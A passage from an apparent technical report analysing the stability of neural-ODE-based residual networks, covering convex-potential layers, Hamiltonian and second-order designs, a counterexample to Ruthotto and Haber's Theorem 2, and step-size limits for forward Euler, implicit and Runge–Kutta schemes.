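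One of their proposed activations shows the difference. It comes from Perona and Malik's method of smoothing images and, with the contrast parameter set to 1, is σ(s) = s/(1 + s²). This function rises until s = 1 and then falls, so large differences, such as edges, smooth out slowly. With one feature and K = 1, the equation is dy/dt = −y/(1 + y²). Solutions starting at 2 and 3 both move towards zero, but the one starting at 2 initially moves faster, at a speed of 0.4 rather than 0.3. The gap between them grows from 1 to about 1.35 by t = 3 and later starts to close.

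By this report's calculation, the gap between two solutions that start very close together near y₀ > 1 grows by a factor of up to (1 + y₀²)/(2y₀). The factor is about 10 at y₀ = 20 and grows without limit as y₀ increases. No single M therefore works for all starting points, even though the norm of every solution decreases. This matters in practice because Theorem 1 does not cover some popular activations, such as Swish, that are slightly non-monotone variants of ReLU.

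### Descending a convex potential

The symmetric layer can also be read as a way of moving downhill. Define ψ(s) as the integral of σ from 0 to s, and let

φ(y) = Σᵢ ψ((Ky + b)ᵢ).

By the chain rule, the gradient of φ is Kᵀσ(Ky + b). The parabolic network is therefore dy/dt = −∇φ(y), so its features move in the direction in which φ decreases fastest. For ReLU, ψ(s) is s²/2 when s is positive and zero otherwise. For tanh, it is ln cosh(s).

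The slope of ψ is σ, so ψ is convex if σ never decreases. φ is then convex too, because it is a sum of convex functions of linear expressions in y. Meunier and colleagues use this construction for a layer in certified classifiers, and *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* (Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues, 2023) bases its non-expansive networks on it.

Convexity gives a second proof of the theorem. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes, so

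φ(ỹ) ≥ φ(y) + ∇φ(y)·(ỹ − y) and φ(y) ≥ φ(ỹ) + ∇φ(ỹ)·(y − ỹ).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling φ(y) and φ(ỹ) leaves

(∇φ(y) − ∇φ(ỹ))·(y − ỹ) ≥ 0.

The left side is −½ times the rate of change of the squared distance, so the distance cannot grow. For the Perona–Malik activation, the potential is ½ln(1 + s²), which flattens out far from zero and is not convex. A point further from the minimum can therefore be on a gentler slope and move towards the minimum more slowly than a nearer point, so the distance between them can grow.

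This proof applies to any differentiable convex potential, not just those built from one layer of hidden units, and the potential may change with time. Meunier and colleagues also allow an extra term Ay, where A is an antisymmetric matrix, which rotates the gap without stretching it. Unlike in Haber and Ruthotto's antisymmetric network, no activation acts on this term, so unequal activation slopes cannot cause it to stretch the gap.

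Designing the layer directly, instead of deriving it from a potential, leaves less freedom. *On approximating ∇f with neural networks* (2019) shows that if a network with one hidden layer is the gradient of some function, each hidden unit's output weights must be a multiple of its input weights. If a network with more hidden layers is a gradient, its first hidden layer can represent only a single feature. Putting a deeper network inside each residual layer would therefore give up either the gradient structure or most of the network's capacity.

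### Which part of a perturbation shrinks

An example with two features and one hidden unit shows what the guarantee leaves open. Let K = [1, −1], use ReLU and set the bias to zero. The equation becomes

dy₁/dt = −ReLU(y₁ − y₂) and dy₂/dt = ReLU(y₁ − y₂).

This describes two cells that exchange heat only when the first is hotter. The sum y₁ + y₂ never changes. While y₁ exceeds y₂, the difference between them decays as e^{−2t}. A solution that starts at (1, 0) therefore tends to (0.5, 0.5), and one that starts at (1.1, 0) tends to (0.55, 0.55). The distance between them at time t is

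0.0707 × √(1 + e^{−4t}),

which is 0.1 at the start, 0.075 at t = 0.5 and 0.071 at t = 1. It never falls below 0.0707.

The initial gap (0.1, 0) is the sum of (0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, −0.05). K maps the first part to zero, so that part passes through the layer unchanged. The second part decays as e^{−2t}. The table gives the effect of several perturbations.

| Starting point | Perturbation | Length at t = 0 | Length at t = 1 | Limit |
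|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| (1, 0) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.141 | 0.019 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0.1, 0) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

In the last row, the input to ReLU is negative for both solutions, so neither moves. Larger weights do not change the limits in the table, although K = [10, −10] makes the second part of the gap decay a hundred times faster.

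A perturbation passes through a layer unchanged if it doesn't change the output of any hidden unit. This happens when Kz = 0, or when the activation is flat between the two inputs, as ReLU is for negative values. If K computes differences between neighbouring pixels, brightening the whole image by a constant amount doesn't change Ky, so that perturbation passes through unchanged, while a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel fades quickly. An attacker who knows the weights can look for perturbations that a layer doesn't shrink, but K usually differs between layers, so the next layer may shrink them.

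A guarantee that every perturbation shrinks needs stronger assumptions. Suppose the slope of σ is always at least a > 0, and K stretches every vector by a factor of at least s > 0. Each product in the proof is then at least a(uᵢ − ũᵢ)², and the distance shrinks at least as fast as e^{−as²t}. K can meet this condition only if there are at least as many hidden units as features, so [1, −1], with one hidden unit and two features, does not meet it. Even with a suitable K, the guaranteed shrinkage can be slow. Sherry and colleagues use a "leaky" ReLU whose slope is 0.01 for negative inputs, which with s = 1 guarantees a reduction of only about 1% per unit of time. Much stronger contraction would bring back the loss of information that Haber and Ruthotto wanted to avoid.

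The proof also implies a limit on what a parabolic network can compute. If the distance between two solutions stays constant for a while, every product in the sum must be zero. Each hidden unit then has the same output for both solutions, so they move at the same velocity and the difference between them keeps the same direction. A parabolic network therefore cannot rotate its features while preserving distances. Meunier and colleagues find a related limit for discrete layers, where some linear maps with a Lipschitz constant of 1 are not the product of any number of linear steps down convex potentials.

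Later work gives a more favourable answer for networks with a single output. In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved that residual networks built from gradient steps of this kind can approximate any scalar function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on a bounded, closed region, if their width and depth may grow. Their theorem does not settle the case of a classifier with several scores, whose output is a vector. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) uses the same symmetric layer with ReLU in transformers, the networks behind current language models.

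## Are energy-conserving networks stable in the same sense?

A parabolic network stops perturbations from growing, but it can also smooth away differences that the classifier needs. To preserve these differences at any depth, Haber and Ruthotto used equations of frictionless motion from mechanics. Chang and colleagues similarly argued that a signal can pass through any number of layers if none damps it. With constant weights, such networks can conserve an energy, so each solution keeps moving without decaying. Conserving energy along each solution is different from satisfying the stability inequality, which compares two solutions.

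### Antisymmetric, Hamiltonian and second-order networks

The antisymmetric network has the equation

dy/dt = σ(½(K − Kᵀ − γI)y + b),

where γ ≥ 0 sets the damping. With γ = 0, its features tend to circle, as they did with K₀.

A Hamiltonian network splits the features into two halves, y and z, and each half drives the other. Haber and Ruthotto's version has one weight matrix, which both halves share. Chang and colleagues found that it could represent too little, and gave each half a symmetric layer:

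dy/dt = K₁ᵀσ(K₁z + b₁) and dz/dt = −K₂ᵀσ(K₂y + b₂).

The right-hand sides are ∇φ₁(z) and −∇φ₂(y), where φ₁ and φ₂ are potentials of the kind that the parabolic network descends. Their sum H = φ₁(z) + φ₂(y) is the energy, or Hamiltonian. If the weights are constant, H changes at the rate

∇φ₁(z)·(−∇φ₂(y)) + ∇φ₂(y)·∇φ₁(z) = 0.

The second-order network applies the symmetric layer to the acceleration:

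d²y/dt² = −Kᵀσ(Ky + b), with dy/dt = 0 at the start.

In a parabolic network, the features move down the potential φ and slow to a stop. Features in an energy-conserving network behave like a ball rolling in a bowl without friction, which passes the lowest point and climbs the other side.

Ruthotto and Haber compared the designs on STL-10, a ten-class set of photographs with few training images. The Hamiltonian network classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, the parabolic network 77.0% and the second-order network 74.3%. The Hamiltonian network had about half as many weights as the other two. As on CIFAR-10, the test images were unperturbed.

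### Reversibility and memory

Training needs the features at every layer to compute derivatives, and an ordinary residual network stores them all. A reversible network can instead recompute them from its output. Chang and colleagues update one half of the features at a time:

y_{j+1} = y_j + hK₁ᵀσ(K₁z_j + b₁),
z_{j+1} = z_j − hK₂ᵀσ(K₂y_{j+1} + b₂).

The second line gives z_j from y_{j+1} and z_{j+1}, and the first then gives y_j. Neither step requires inverting σ or a weight matrix. The second-order network is also reversible, since any two neighbouring layers determine the one before them.

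This saves memory at most layers but requires computing them again. Chang and colleagues trained a Hamiltonian network with 1,202 layers on a single graphics processor with 10 GB of memory. It reached 93.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.07% for an ordinary residual network with the same depth and twice as many weights.

A layer can be reversible in exact arithmetic and still be reconstructed inaccurately. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with the linear layer y_{j+1} = y_j + βz_j, z_{j+1} = z_j + αy_{j+1}, which is reversible for every α and β. If both are 0.5, each layer multiplies one direction by 1.64 and another by 0.61. Going backwards, the direction that shrank now grows, so a rounding error can grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁰ over 50 layers. With α = −0.5 and β still 0.5, no direction grows steadily. The minus sign in the Hamiltonian network has the same effect in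 this linear case if the time step is small enough.

### Bounded energy and bounded distance

For the second-order network, the energy is

E = ½‖dy/dt‖² + φ(y).

With constant weights, the energy's rate of change is (dy/dt)·(−∇φ(y)) + ∇φ(y)·(dy/dt) = 0. Since φ is never negative for tanh or ReLU, the features cannot move faster than √(2φ(y₀)), where y₀ is the starting point. With tanh, conservation of energy also keeps the features within a bounded region, because φ rises in every direction they can move.

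Conserving energy does not keep nearby solutions close together. For example, if one of two identical pendulums starts slightly higher than the other, each stays within its own arc, but the wider swing takes slightly longer. They gradually fall out of step and eventually swing in opposite directions. The distance between them can then reach almost the full width of the arc, however small it was at first.

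Haber and Ruthotto ran two of their networks for 5,000 identical layers and observed that the features neither exploded nor vanished. They started from (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1), with tanh activations and no bias. Because tanh is an odd function, the two solutions remain mirror images, and the distance between them is always twice the size of either one. The distance must therefore stay bounded whenever the features do, so the experiment doesn't test the two properties separately.

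With ReLU, the features can grow without bound even when the energy is constant. In an example worked out for this report, a single feature with K = 1 and no bias follows d²y/dt² = −ReLU(y), starting from rest at A > 0. The solution is A cos t until it reaches zero at t = π/2, moving at speed A. ReLU is zero for negative inputs, so the feature then continues at the same speed, as −A(t − π/2). The energy is A²/2 throughout. Two solutions that start at 1 and 1.1 are 0.84 apart at T = 10 and 9.8 apart at T = 100. For any two positive starting points, the distance at T > π/2 is T − π/2 times the initial distance, so no M independent of T exists.

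### The last step of Theorem 2

This example contradicts Ruthotto and Haber's Theorem 2, which states that a second-order network with constant weights satisfies the stability inequality if |σ(s)| ≤ |s| for every s. Both ReLU and tanh meet this condition.

The proof leaves out the bias and begins with a single solution. It defines an energy,

½(‖dy/dt‖² + (Ky)·σ(Ky)),

and compares it with the energy ½(‖du/dt‖² + ‖Ku‖²) of the linear equation d²u/dt² = −KᵀKu, started from the same point. The linear energy is constant, so the proof concludes that the network's energy is bounded. It then applies the same argument to the initial condition y₀ − ỹ₀ and derives the stability inequality.

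That last step treats the gap z = y − ỹ as if it were itself a solution of the network's equation. Subtracting the equations for y and ỹ gives

d²z/dt² = −Kᵀ(σ(Ky) − σ(Kỹ)),

whereas the network's equation would have σ(Ky − Kỹ) in place of the difference. For a nonlinear σ these are not the same. With tanh and inputs of 1 and 0.5, the difference of the activations is 0.299, but the activation of the difference is 0.462.

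If σ is the identity, the two expressions agree and the conclusion is correct. Each component of the gap along an eigenvector of KᵀK then oscillates as cos(ωt), where ω² is the eigenvalue, so M = 1. The weights must still be constant, because otherwise the gap can grow. Suppose a single feature has K = 2 whenever it moves towards zero and K = 1 whenever it moves away. A solution starting from rest at 1 reaches zero at speed 2, then comes to rest at −2. Each such swing takes 3π/4 ≈ 2.4 units of time and doubles the distance between any two solutions that start from rest. Ruthotto and Haber say that weaker results are possible for weights that change at a bounded rate, but do not state one.

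The theorem also needs a condition on the sign of σ. As written, it allows σ(s) = −s, which turns the equation into d²y/dt² = KᵀKy and makes solutions grow exponentially. If σ(s) always has the same sign as s or is zero, the energy bound for a single solution limits how fast the features move. Without a bias, their speed never exceeds ‖Ky₀‖.

### A counterexample with tanh

The ReLU example depends on a region where the force is zero. The equation d²y/dt² = −tanh(y) also violates the stability inequality, even though its force is zero only at y = 0 and every solution stays bounded. The calculation below was also done for this report.

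If the oscillation starts from rest at a small amplitude A, tanh(y) is approximately y − y³/3. Substituting y = A cos(ωt) and matching the terms in cos(ωt) gives ω² = 1 − A²/4, so the frequency is about 1 − A²/8. Larger oscillations are slower because the restoring force tanh(y) grows more slowly with y than a linear spring's.

A more exact calculation from the energy equation gives a frequency of 0.97065 at A = 0.5 and a frequency 0.00011 lower at A = 0.501. The two solutions start 0.001 apart and slowly fall out of phase. The gap between them peaks just before t = 400 at 0.022, about 22 times its initial size. The simpler formula, 1 − A²/8, predicts a factor of 25.

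At about t = 28,500, the solutions are in opposite phase and the gap is close to 1, which is 1,000 times its initial size. An initial gap of 0.0001 would also grow to about 1, but it would take ten times as long. Any proposed M therefore fails for a small enough initial gap and a large enough T.

However, the gap grows slowly. Its peaks increase roughly in proportion to t until the solutions are far out of phase, and up to T = 10 the gap exceeds its initial size by less than 15%. This growth would hardly affect a network with a short final time.

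Linear growth is a property of this single oscillator and does not hold for second-order networks in general. A small gap z satisfies d²z/dt² = −KᵀDKz, where D holds the activation slopes along the solution. These slopes rise and fall as the features oscillate, much as K did in the switching example. With several features, they can vary in more complicated ways, and energy conservation alone does not rule out exponential growth. The logarithmic norm does not rule it out either, because for one feature with K = 1 and slope d it equals |1 − d|/2, which is positive unless d = 1.

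### Later results on Hamiltonian networks

Galimberti, Furieri and colleagues (2021), in *Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks Guaranteeing Non-vanishing Gradients by Design*, found the same drift in an antisymmetric network with two features:

dy₁/dt = −ε tanh(y₂) and dy₂/dt = ε tanh(y₁).

This is the K₀ network running in the opposite direction, with speed ε. They prove that each solution travels round a closed loop of constant energy, and that loops with higher energy take longer. Two solutions on neighbouring loops therefore drift apart until the distance between them is comparable to the width of the loop. The unbounded growth found earlier for K₀ required time-varying biases, but here all the weights are constant and ε can be arbitrarily small.

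The example refutes an earlier conjecture that gradients cannot explode in such a network if its weights are constant and its features change slowly. It also conflicts with *A unified framework for Hamiltonian deep neural networks* (2021), by three of the same researchers, which argued that the stability of these equations rules out both vanishing and exploding gradients.

Only the claim about vanishing gradients survived. Let S be the matrix of derivatives of the final features with respect to those at an earlier time. For a broad class of Hamiltonian networks, Galimberti and colleagues prove that

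SᵀΩS = Ω,

where Ω is a constant antisymmetric matrix that describes how the features drive each other. A matrix S with this property is called symplectic. Taking norms gives ‖Ω‖ ≤ ‖S‖²‖Ω‖, so ‖S‖ is at least 1. This holds for any depth and any weights, including weights that change between layers, and a suitable discretisation preserves it. At every point, at least one direction of perturbation does not shrink.

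This is a lower bound, but robustness requires an upper bound. In Chang and colleagues' network, Ω pairs each feature in y with one in z, so the stretching factors of S come in reciprocal pairs. If one direction shrinks by half, another doubles. M can therefore equal 1 only if every factor equals 1 at every point. The network would then be a rigid motion of its features, which cannot separate classes that a linear classifier could not already separate in the initial features. A Hamiltonian network of this kind must therefore stretch some perturbations for its nonlinear layers to be useful.

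Galimberti and colleagues obtain an upper bound of √n·e^{QT} for n features, where Q increases with the square of ‖K‖. They suggest penalising large weights to keep this bound small. In a 32-layer network trained on a toy two-class problem, the measured norms of S stayed between 1 and 11. This amplification is moderate, but measurements along particular solutions do not bound the norm for other inputs. *Symplectic Neural Networks Based on Dynamical Systems* (2024) gives the same lower bound for a related family of networks and also recommends penalising the weights, because gradients can still explode.

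Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate modified the equation to obtain robustness in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs* (2022). In their networks, a suitable choice of one scalar parameter makes all solutions converge exponentially toward one another. They tested the networks on noisy images of handwritten digits. Exponential convergence eventually shrinks every perturbation, so such a network cannot also keep ‖S‖ at or above 1 at every depth.

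## How small must the time step be?

The proofs for the symmetric layer compare solutions of a differential equation, and these solutions change direction continuously. A residual network computes a direction once per layer and moves in a straight line for a time h. If h is too large, the network overshoots, and two inputs that the equation would bring together can end up further apart. *Dynamical Systems' Based Neural Networks* (Celledoni, Murari and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the choice of equation and the choice of numerical scheme as separate decisions, because a network can lack a property that its equation has.

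### The forward Euler condition

Let z be a small gap along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, so that dz/dt = λz. One forward Euler step gives

z_{j+1} = z_j + hλz_j = (1 + hλ)z_j.

N layers with the same J multiply the gap by (1 + hλ)^N, which stays bounded at every depth only if |1 + hλ| ≤ 1. Haber and Ruthotto state this condition as a lemma.

To turn it into a limit on h, write λ = −a + iω, where a is the rate of decay and ω the frequency of rotation. Then

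|1 + hλ|² = 1 − 2ah + h²(a² + ω²),

which is at most 1 when h ≤ 2a/(a² + ω²). Without rotation, the limit is 2/a. Between 1/a and 2/a, the gap changes sign at every layer but still shrinks. Above 2/a, it changes sign and grows. If a = 0 and ω is not zero, no positive h satisfies the condition.

As with the differential equation, a gap can grow temporarily even when the eigenvalues meet the stability condition. The matrix A = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] has eigenvalues of −1, so h = 1 makes 1 + hλ zero. But I + A = [[0, 10], [0, 0]] turns a gap of (0, 1) into (10, 0). A second identical layer would remove this gap, but a trained network's next layer has different weights, so it may not. A safe condition is ‖I + hJ‖ ≤ 1, which rules out growth in every layer. For a symmetric J, the eigenvalue and norm conditions agree because the norm of a symmetric matrix is its largest absolute eigenvalue.

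### A limit for the symmetric layer

The Jacobian of the symmetric layer is −KᵀDK, whose eigenvalues lie between −L‖K‖² and 0, where L is now the largest slope of the activation. The forward Euler condition then suggests the limit

h ≤ 2/(L‖K‖²).

A direct proof shows that this limit makes the layer non-expansive, and it also covers ReLU, which has no derivative at zero. Take two inputs y and ỹ with gap z. Let w = σ(Ky + b) − σ(Kỹ + b) be the difference between their hidden units after the activation. The gap after the layer is z − hKᵀw, and its squared length is

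‖z‖² − 2h(Kz)·w + h²‖Kᵀw‖².

The middle term reduces the distance, and the last term is the overshoot. For each hidden unit, wᵢ has the same sign as (Kz)ᵢ, or is zero, and its size is at most L|(Kz)ᵢ|. Therefore (Kz)ᵢwᵢ ≥ wᵢ²/L, and summing over the units gives (Kz)·w ≥ ‖w‖²/L. Since Kᵀ stretches w by at most ‖K‖, the squared length after the layer is at most

‖z‖² − h(2/L − h‖K‖²)‖w‖².

The bracket is non-negative exactly when h ≤ 2/(L‖K‖²), and the distance then cannot grow. If every layer satisfies its own bound, the stack of layers is non-expansive, even if the weights change sharply from one layer to the next.

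Sherry and colleagues obtain the same limit from a general theorem about Runge–Kutta schemes, a family that includes forward Euler. Their algorithm listing gives the stricter condition hL‖K‖² ≤ 1, under which the layer never overshoots. Celledoni and colleagues state the limit for activations with L = 1. A guarantee that holds for all biases cannot allow a larger step. With suitable biases, every hidden unit has slope L, and the layer multiplies a gap between two inputs by 1 − hL‖K‖² if the gap lies in the direction that K stretches most. This factor is below −1 when h exceeds the limit, so the gap grows.

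The example K = [1, −1] with ReLU has L = 1 and ‖K‖² = 2, so the limit is h = 1. The table shows what one layer does to the inputs (1, 0) and (1.1, 0), which start 0.1 apart.

| h | New position of (1, 0) | Factor on the difference y₁ − y₂ | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.079 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.071 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.100 |
| 1.5 | (−0.5, 1.5) | −2 | 0.158 |
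| 2 | (−1, 2) | −3 | 0.224 |

At h = 1.5, the part of the gap that K detects changes from (0.05, −0.05) to (−0.1, 0.1). The other part, (0.05, 0.05), stays the same, so the distance between the two inputs becomes 0.158. The second feature is now larger than the first for both inputs, so ReLU returns zero and further identical layers leave the distance unchanged. But if the weights alternate between [1, −1] and [−1, 1], every layer doubles the detected part, and by this report's calculation the distance reaches about 72 after ten layers.

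The sum y₁ + y₂ stays at 1 for every h in the table. Celledoni and colleagues note that all Runge–Kutta schemes preserve such linear sums at any step size. A network can therefore conserve a quantity exactly and still amplify perturbations.

Some applications need a step strictly below the limit. Sherry and colleagues want the iterates to converge when an algorithm repeatedly applies an image denoiser, but non-expansiveness alone does not ensure this. For example, at the limit h = 1, the layer sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), and with the identity in place of ReLU, applying it repeatedly would keep swapping the two features. Sherry and colleagues show that hL‖K‖² < 2 in every layer is enough for convergence if the map has a fixed point.

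### Finer images need smaller steps

Numerical analysts know this limit from the heat equation. In the row of cells described earlier, let neighbouring cells be a distance Δx apart and let K divide each temperature difference by Δx. The forward Euler step is then

yᵢ + (h/Δx²)(yᵢ₋₁ − 2yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁).

K stretches a pattern most when its values alternate between 1 and −1 from cell to cell, because neighbouring values then differ by 2. For a long row, ‖K‖² is close to 4/Δx², so the limit becomes h ≤ Δx²/2. Halving the spacing therefore quarters the largest allowed step and quadruples the number of layers needed to reach the same T. For example, the largest step falls from 0.5 at Δx = 1 to 0.125 at Δx = 0.5.

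The alternating pattern determines the limit even though it is the first to disappear under the exact equation. Above the limit, each step multiplies the pattern by a factor below −1, so it changes sign and grows. At h = 0.6 and Δx = 1, the factor is −1.4, and after ten layers the pattern is about 29 times as strong. A smooth image can look unaffected for several layers before a tiny alternating component grows large enough to dominate it.

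Converting filters from coarse to fine images, as Ruthotto and Haber suggest, also changes the step limit. If the filter computes a first difference, halving the spacing doubles its weights, so ‖K‖² quadruples and the limit falls to a quarter. If it computes a second difference, its weights quadruple and the limit falls to a sixteenth. Keeping the same weights avoids this reduction but changes the equation.

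In *Randomness and signal propagation in physics-informed neural networks (PINNs)*, Tucny, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a small network whose time step is twice the stability limit for diffusion alone. It has 15 layers of eight features arranged in a ring, with weights that represent diffusion combined with steady movement along the ring. Each layer computes −1 times a feature, plus 1.5 times one neighbour and 0.5 times the other, and then applies tanh. Each layer therefore multiplies an alternating pattern by −1 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −3 before applying tanh. Tucny and colleagues observed checkerboard oscillations both in this network and in the corresponding linear scheme. Tanh keeps the features between −1 and 1, but it does not remove the oscillations. Nobody trained these weights, so the experiment does not show how often training produces such an instability.

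### Why one input's path is not enough

Ruthotto and Haber state the forward Euler condition for "a given example", with J evaluated at that example's features in each layer. A time step that meets this condition may be too large for a nearby input, because J depends on the features and a perturbed input can have larger activation slopes.

With K = [1, −1] and ReLU again, suppose the input is (0, 0.01). The input to ReLU is −0.01, so the features do not change and J is zero in every layer. The condition therefore holds for any h, including h = 10. Perturbing the input to (0.1, 0.01) changes the input to ReLU to 0.09, and one layer with h = 10 moves the features to (−0.8, 0.91). The distance between the original and perturbed features grows from 0.1 to 1.2, although the original input's path met the condition at every layer.

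Smooth activations have the same problem. The slope of tanh is 1 at an input of 0 but about 0.01 at an input of 3, so a path along which all hidden units stay near 3 appears to allow steps a hundred times as large as a path near 0. The limit 2/(L‖K‖²) avoids this problem because it uses the largest slope anywhere. It therefore applies to every pair of inputs and requires no test images.

An argument worked out for this report shows that the step size can also be checked over a smaller region. Suppose ‖I + hJ‖ ≤ 1 at every point within a distance ε of the original path, in every layer. If a perturbed input starts within ε, the straight line between the two sets of features lies in this region. Each layer multiplies the gap between them by the average of I + hJ along that line, so the gap cannot grow, and the perturbed features are still within ε when they enter the next layer. This can allow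 a larger step than the global limit, but it requires bounding J over the whole region for each input. An adaptive solver makes it even harder to compare the two paths, since it may choose different steps for the two inputs.

### Ruthotto and Haber's safeguard

Ruthotto and Haber fixed h = 1 in their experiments and kept the entries of the filters in K between −1 and 1. They argued that rescaling K can account for the step size. This is exactly true for ReLU, because multiplying K and b by √h has the same effect as multiplying the layer by h. The condition for non-expansiveness then becomes ‖K‖² ≤ 2, but limiting each entry separately does not keep ‖K‖ this small.

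By this report's calculation, a single-channel 3 × 3 filter whose entries are all 1 has ‖K‖ of about 9. Away from the borders it adds up nine pixels, so it multiplies a uniform image by 9, and no filter with entries between −1 and 1 can have a larger norm. The proof would therefore require

h ≤ 2/81 ≈ 0.025,

and h = 1 is about forty times too large. With ReLU and no bias, one layer with h = 1 turns a uniform positive image of brightness y into one of brightness y − 81y = −80y. Two images whose brightness differs by 0.01 then differ by 0.8.

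In the worst case, the limit on h shrinks as the number of channels grows. Ruthotto and Haber's networks for STL-10 used between 16 and 128 channels. If every filter between c input channels and c hidden channels consists of ones, ‖K‖ is about 9c, which limits h to about 0.0001 for 16 channels and 0.0000015 for 128. For h = 1 to be safe whatever the signs of the weights, every weight would have to stay below about 0.16 in magnitude with one channel and 0.001 with 128.

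Trained filters rarely consist of equal entries, and Ruthotto and Haber also penalise large weights. If the entries are random and independent with standard deviation s, a rough estimate is ‖K‖ ≈ 6s√c. With 128 channels, h = 1 is then safe only if s is below about 0.02. This requirement is much weaker than the one for equal entries, but it still keeps s far inside the permitted range of −1 to 1. Whether the trained networks met the condition depends on their actual norms, which those limits do not determine.

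These calculations leave out normalisation, which the experiments included. Before the activation, Ruthotto and Haber divide the values at each pixel by √(S + 0.001), where S is the sum of their squares over all channels. This keeps the values small but can increase the layer's sensitivity. For one channel, normalisation followed by ReLU acts like a single monotone activation, s/√(s² + 0.001) for positive s, whose slope near zero is about 32. With L = 32, the limit for the filter of ones falls from 0.025 to about 0.0008. A trained scaling factor changes this value further. The proof also requires an activation that acts on each hidden unit separately, but with several channels, normalisation mixes them before ReLU acts.

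Sherry and colleagues enforce the limit by taking more steps. Whenever an update makes K too large for its step, they divide the layer into

N = ⌈hL‖K‖²/2⌉

equal steps with the same weights, where the brackets mean rounding up. For the filter of ones with h = 1, this gives 41 steps. The alternative is to scale K down after each update, which keeps the depth fixed but changes the equation that the layer represents. Splitting keeps the equation and the number of weights, but the network becomes deeper and slower as its weights grow. Sherry and colleagues use a penalty on large weights, and argue that this also stops the depth from growing without bound during training.

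### Forward Euler and rotations

Celledoni and colleagues describe sufficiently small steps as an approach that always works, at the cost of many layers. Pure rotations are an exception for forward Euler. If λ = iω, each layer changes the length of a gap by a factor of

|1 + ihω| = √(1 + h²ω²),

which is greater than 1 for every positive h. Geometrically, the scheme moves along a tangent to the circle on which the exact solution travels, and every other point on a tangent lies outside the circle.

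With h = 0.1 and ω = 1, as in the K₀ example, ten layers widen the gap by the 5% seen earlier, but 1,000 layers multiply it by about 145. Haber and Ruthotto's statement that this rotation preserves distances is therefore almost true for ten layers but false for 1,000.

For a fixed T, smaller steps reduce the growth. The total factor is approximately e^{hω²T/2}, so with ω = 1 and T = 100 it falls from 145 at h = 0.1 to 12 at h = 0.05 and 1.6 at h = 0.01. Keeping the growth below 5% requires h of about 0.001, or roughly 100,000 layers. For any fixed h, the growth increases without limit as layers are added, so no M independent of depth exists.

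Haber and Ruthotto compensate by adding damping. The earlier formula, h ≤ 2a/(a² + ω²), requires a decay rate a of at least 0.0501 when h = 0.1 and ω = 1. At exactly this value, the linear network keeps a gap the same size, but the differential equation shrinks it by a factor of about 150 over T = 100. The scheme's error cancels the damping, so the discrete network preserves information that the differential equation would lose. Eigenvalues with higher frequencies need more damping.

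### Other numerical schemes

Implicit schemes remove the step limit for the symmetric layer. Implicit Euler uses the direction at the end of the step, y_{j+1} = y_j + hF(y_{j+1}). Let z and z′ be the gaps before and after the step, and let ΔF be the difference between the two directions at the end. Then z = z′ − hΔF, so

‖z‖² = ‖z′‖² − 2h z′·ΔF + h²‖ΔF‖².

For a symmetric layer with a monotone activation, z′·ΔF is never positive, so the right side is at least ‖z′‖². The gap therefore cannot grow, whatever the value of h.

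The implicit midpoint scheme uses the direction halfway along the step, y_{j+1} = y_j + hF((y_j + y_{j+1})/2). Now let ΔF be the difference between the directions at the two midpoints. Since z′ − z = hΔF,

‖z′‖² − ‖z‖² = (z′ − z)·(z′ + z) = h ΔF·(z′ + z).

The gap between the midpoints is (z + z′)/2, so the last expression cannot be positive either. For a linear equation, this scheme multiplies a gap along an eigenvector by

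(1 + hλ/2)/(1 − hλ/2),

which mathematicians call a Cayley transform. Its absolute value is exactly 1 when λ is imaginary, so the scheme preserves linear rotations at every step size. Implicit Euler instead damps them by the same factor by which forward Euler amplifies them.

The proofs for implicit Euler and the midpoint scheme both rule out growth in a gap, but only implicit Euler reproduces the rapid decay under strong contraction. For the filter of ones with h = 1, the most negative value of hλ is −81. Implicit Euler reduces the corresponding part of the gap to about 1% of its size, while the midpoint scheme reverses its sign and leaves 95% of its size.

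The drawback of an implicit step is that y_{j+1} appears on both sides of the equation, so evaluating each layer requires solving a system of nonlinear equations. Sherry and colleagues note that an implicit Euler step for the symmetric layer minimises hφ(y′) + ½‖y′ − y‖² over the new features y′, where φ is the layer's convex potential. This problem has an explicit solution for certain K, such as some orthogonal matrices, but these constraints can be difficult to impose on convolutions.

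Explicit schemes of higher order avoid this problem by evaluating F several times per step. Heun's method averages F at the start of the step and at a forward Euler prediction of its end. RK4, the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta scheme, combines four evaluations. Sherry and colleagues prove that both keep the symmetric layer non-expansive under the same limit as forward Euler, hL‖K‖² ≤ 2, so their greater accuracy does not come with a larger proven step. The matrix they print for Heun's method has the wrong sign, but the conclusion is correct. Every explicit Runge–Kutta scheme has some step limit, because on a linear equation it multiplies the gap by a polynomial in hλ, which becomes arbitrarily large in magnitude as hλ goes to minus infinity.

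Tucny and colleagues find that both RK4 and Crank–Nicolson, an implicit scheme, give stable results for their small network. At their original step size, the alternating pattern has hλ = −4. Each Crank–Nicolson step multiplies this pattern by −1/3, but by this report's calculation, each RK4 step multiplies it by 5. The RK4 result is therefore stable only with a smaller step or a starting signal that lacks the pattern.

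Second-order and Hamiltonian networks call for another type of scheme. For the second-order network, Haber and Ruthotto recommend leapfrog, which computes each layer from the previous two:

y_{j+1} = 2y_j − y_{j−1} − h²Kᵀσ(Ky_j + b).

If σ is the identity, a component with frequency ω changes at each step by factors r that satisfy r² − (2 − h²ω²)r + 1 = 0. The two solutions multiply to 1, and both have absolute value 1 when hω < 2. When hω > 2, one has absolute value above 1 and the component grows exponentially. Since ω is at most ‖K‖, steps below 2/‖K‖ prevent exponential growth in the linear case. For ‖K‖ = 9, this allows h up to 0.22, nine times the limit for the parabolic network. Halving the pixel spacing only halves this limit. Ruthotto and Haber's h = 1 would still be too large for the filter of ones.

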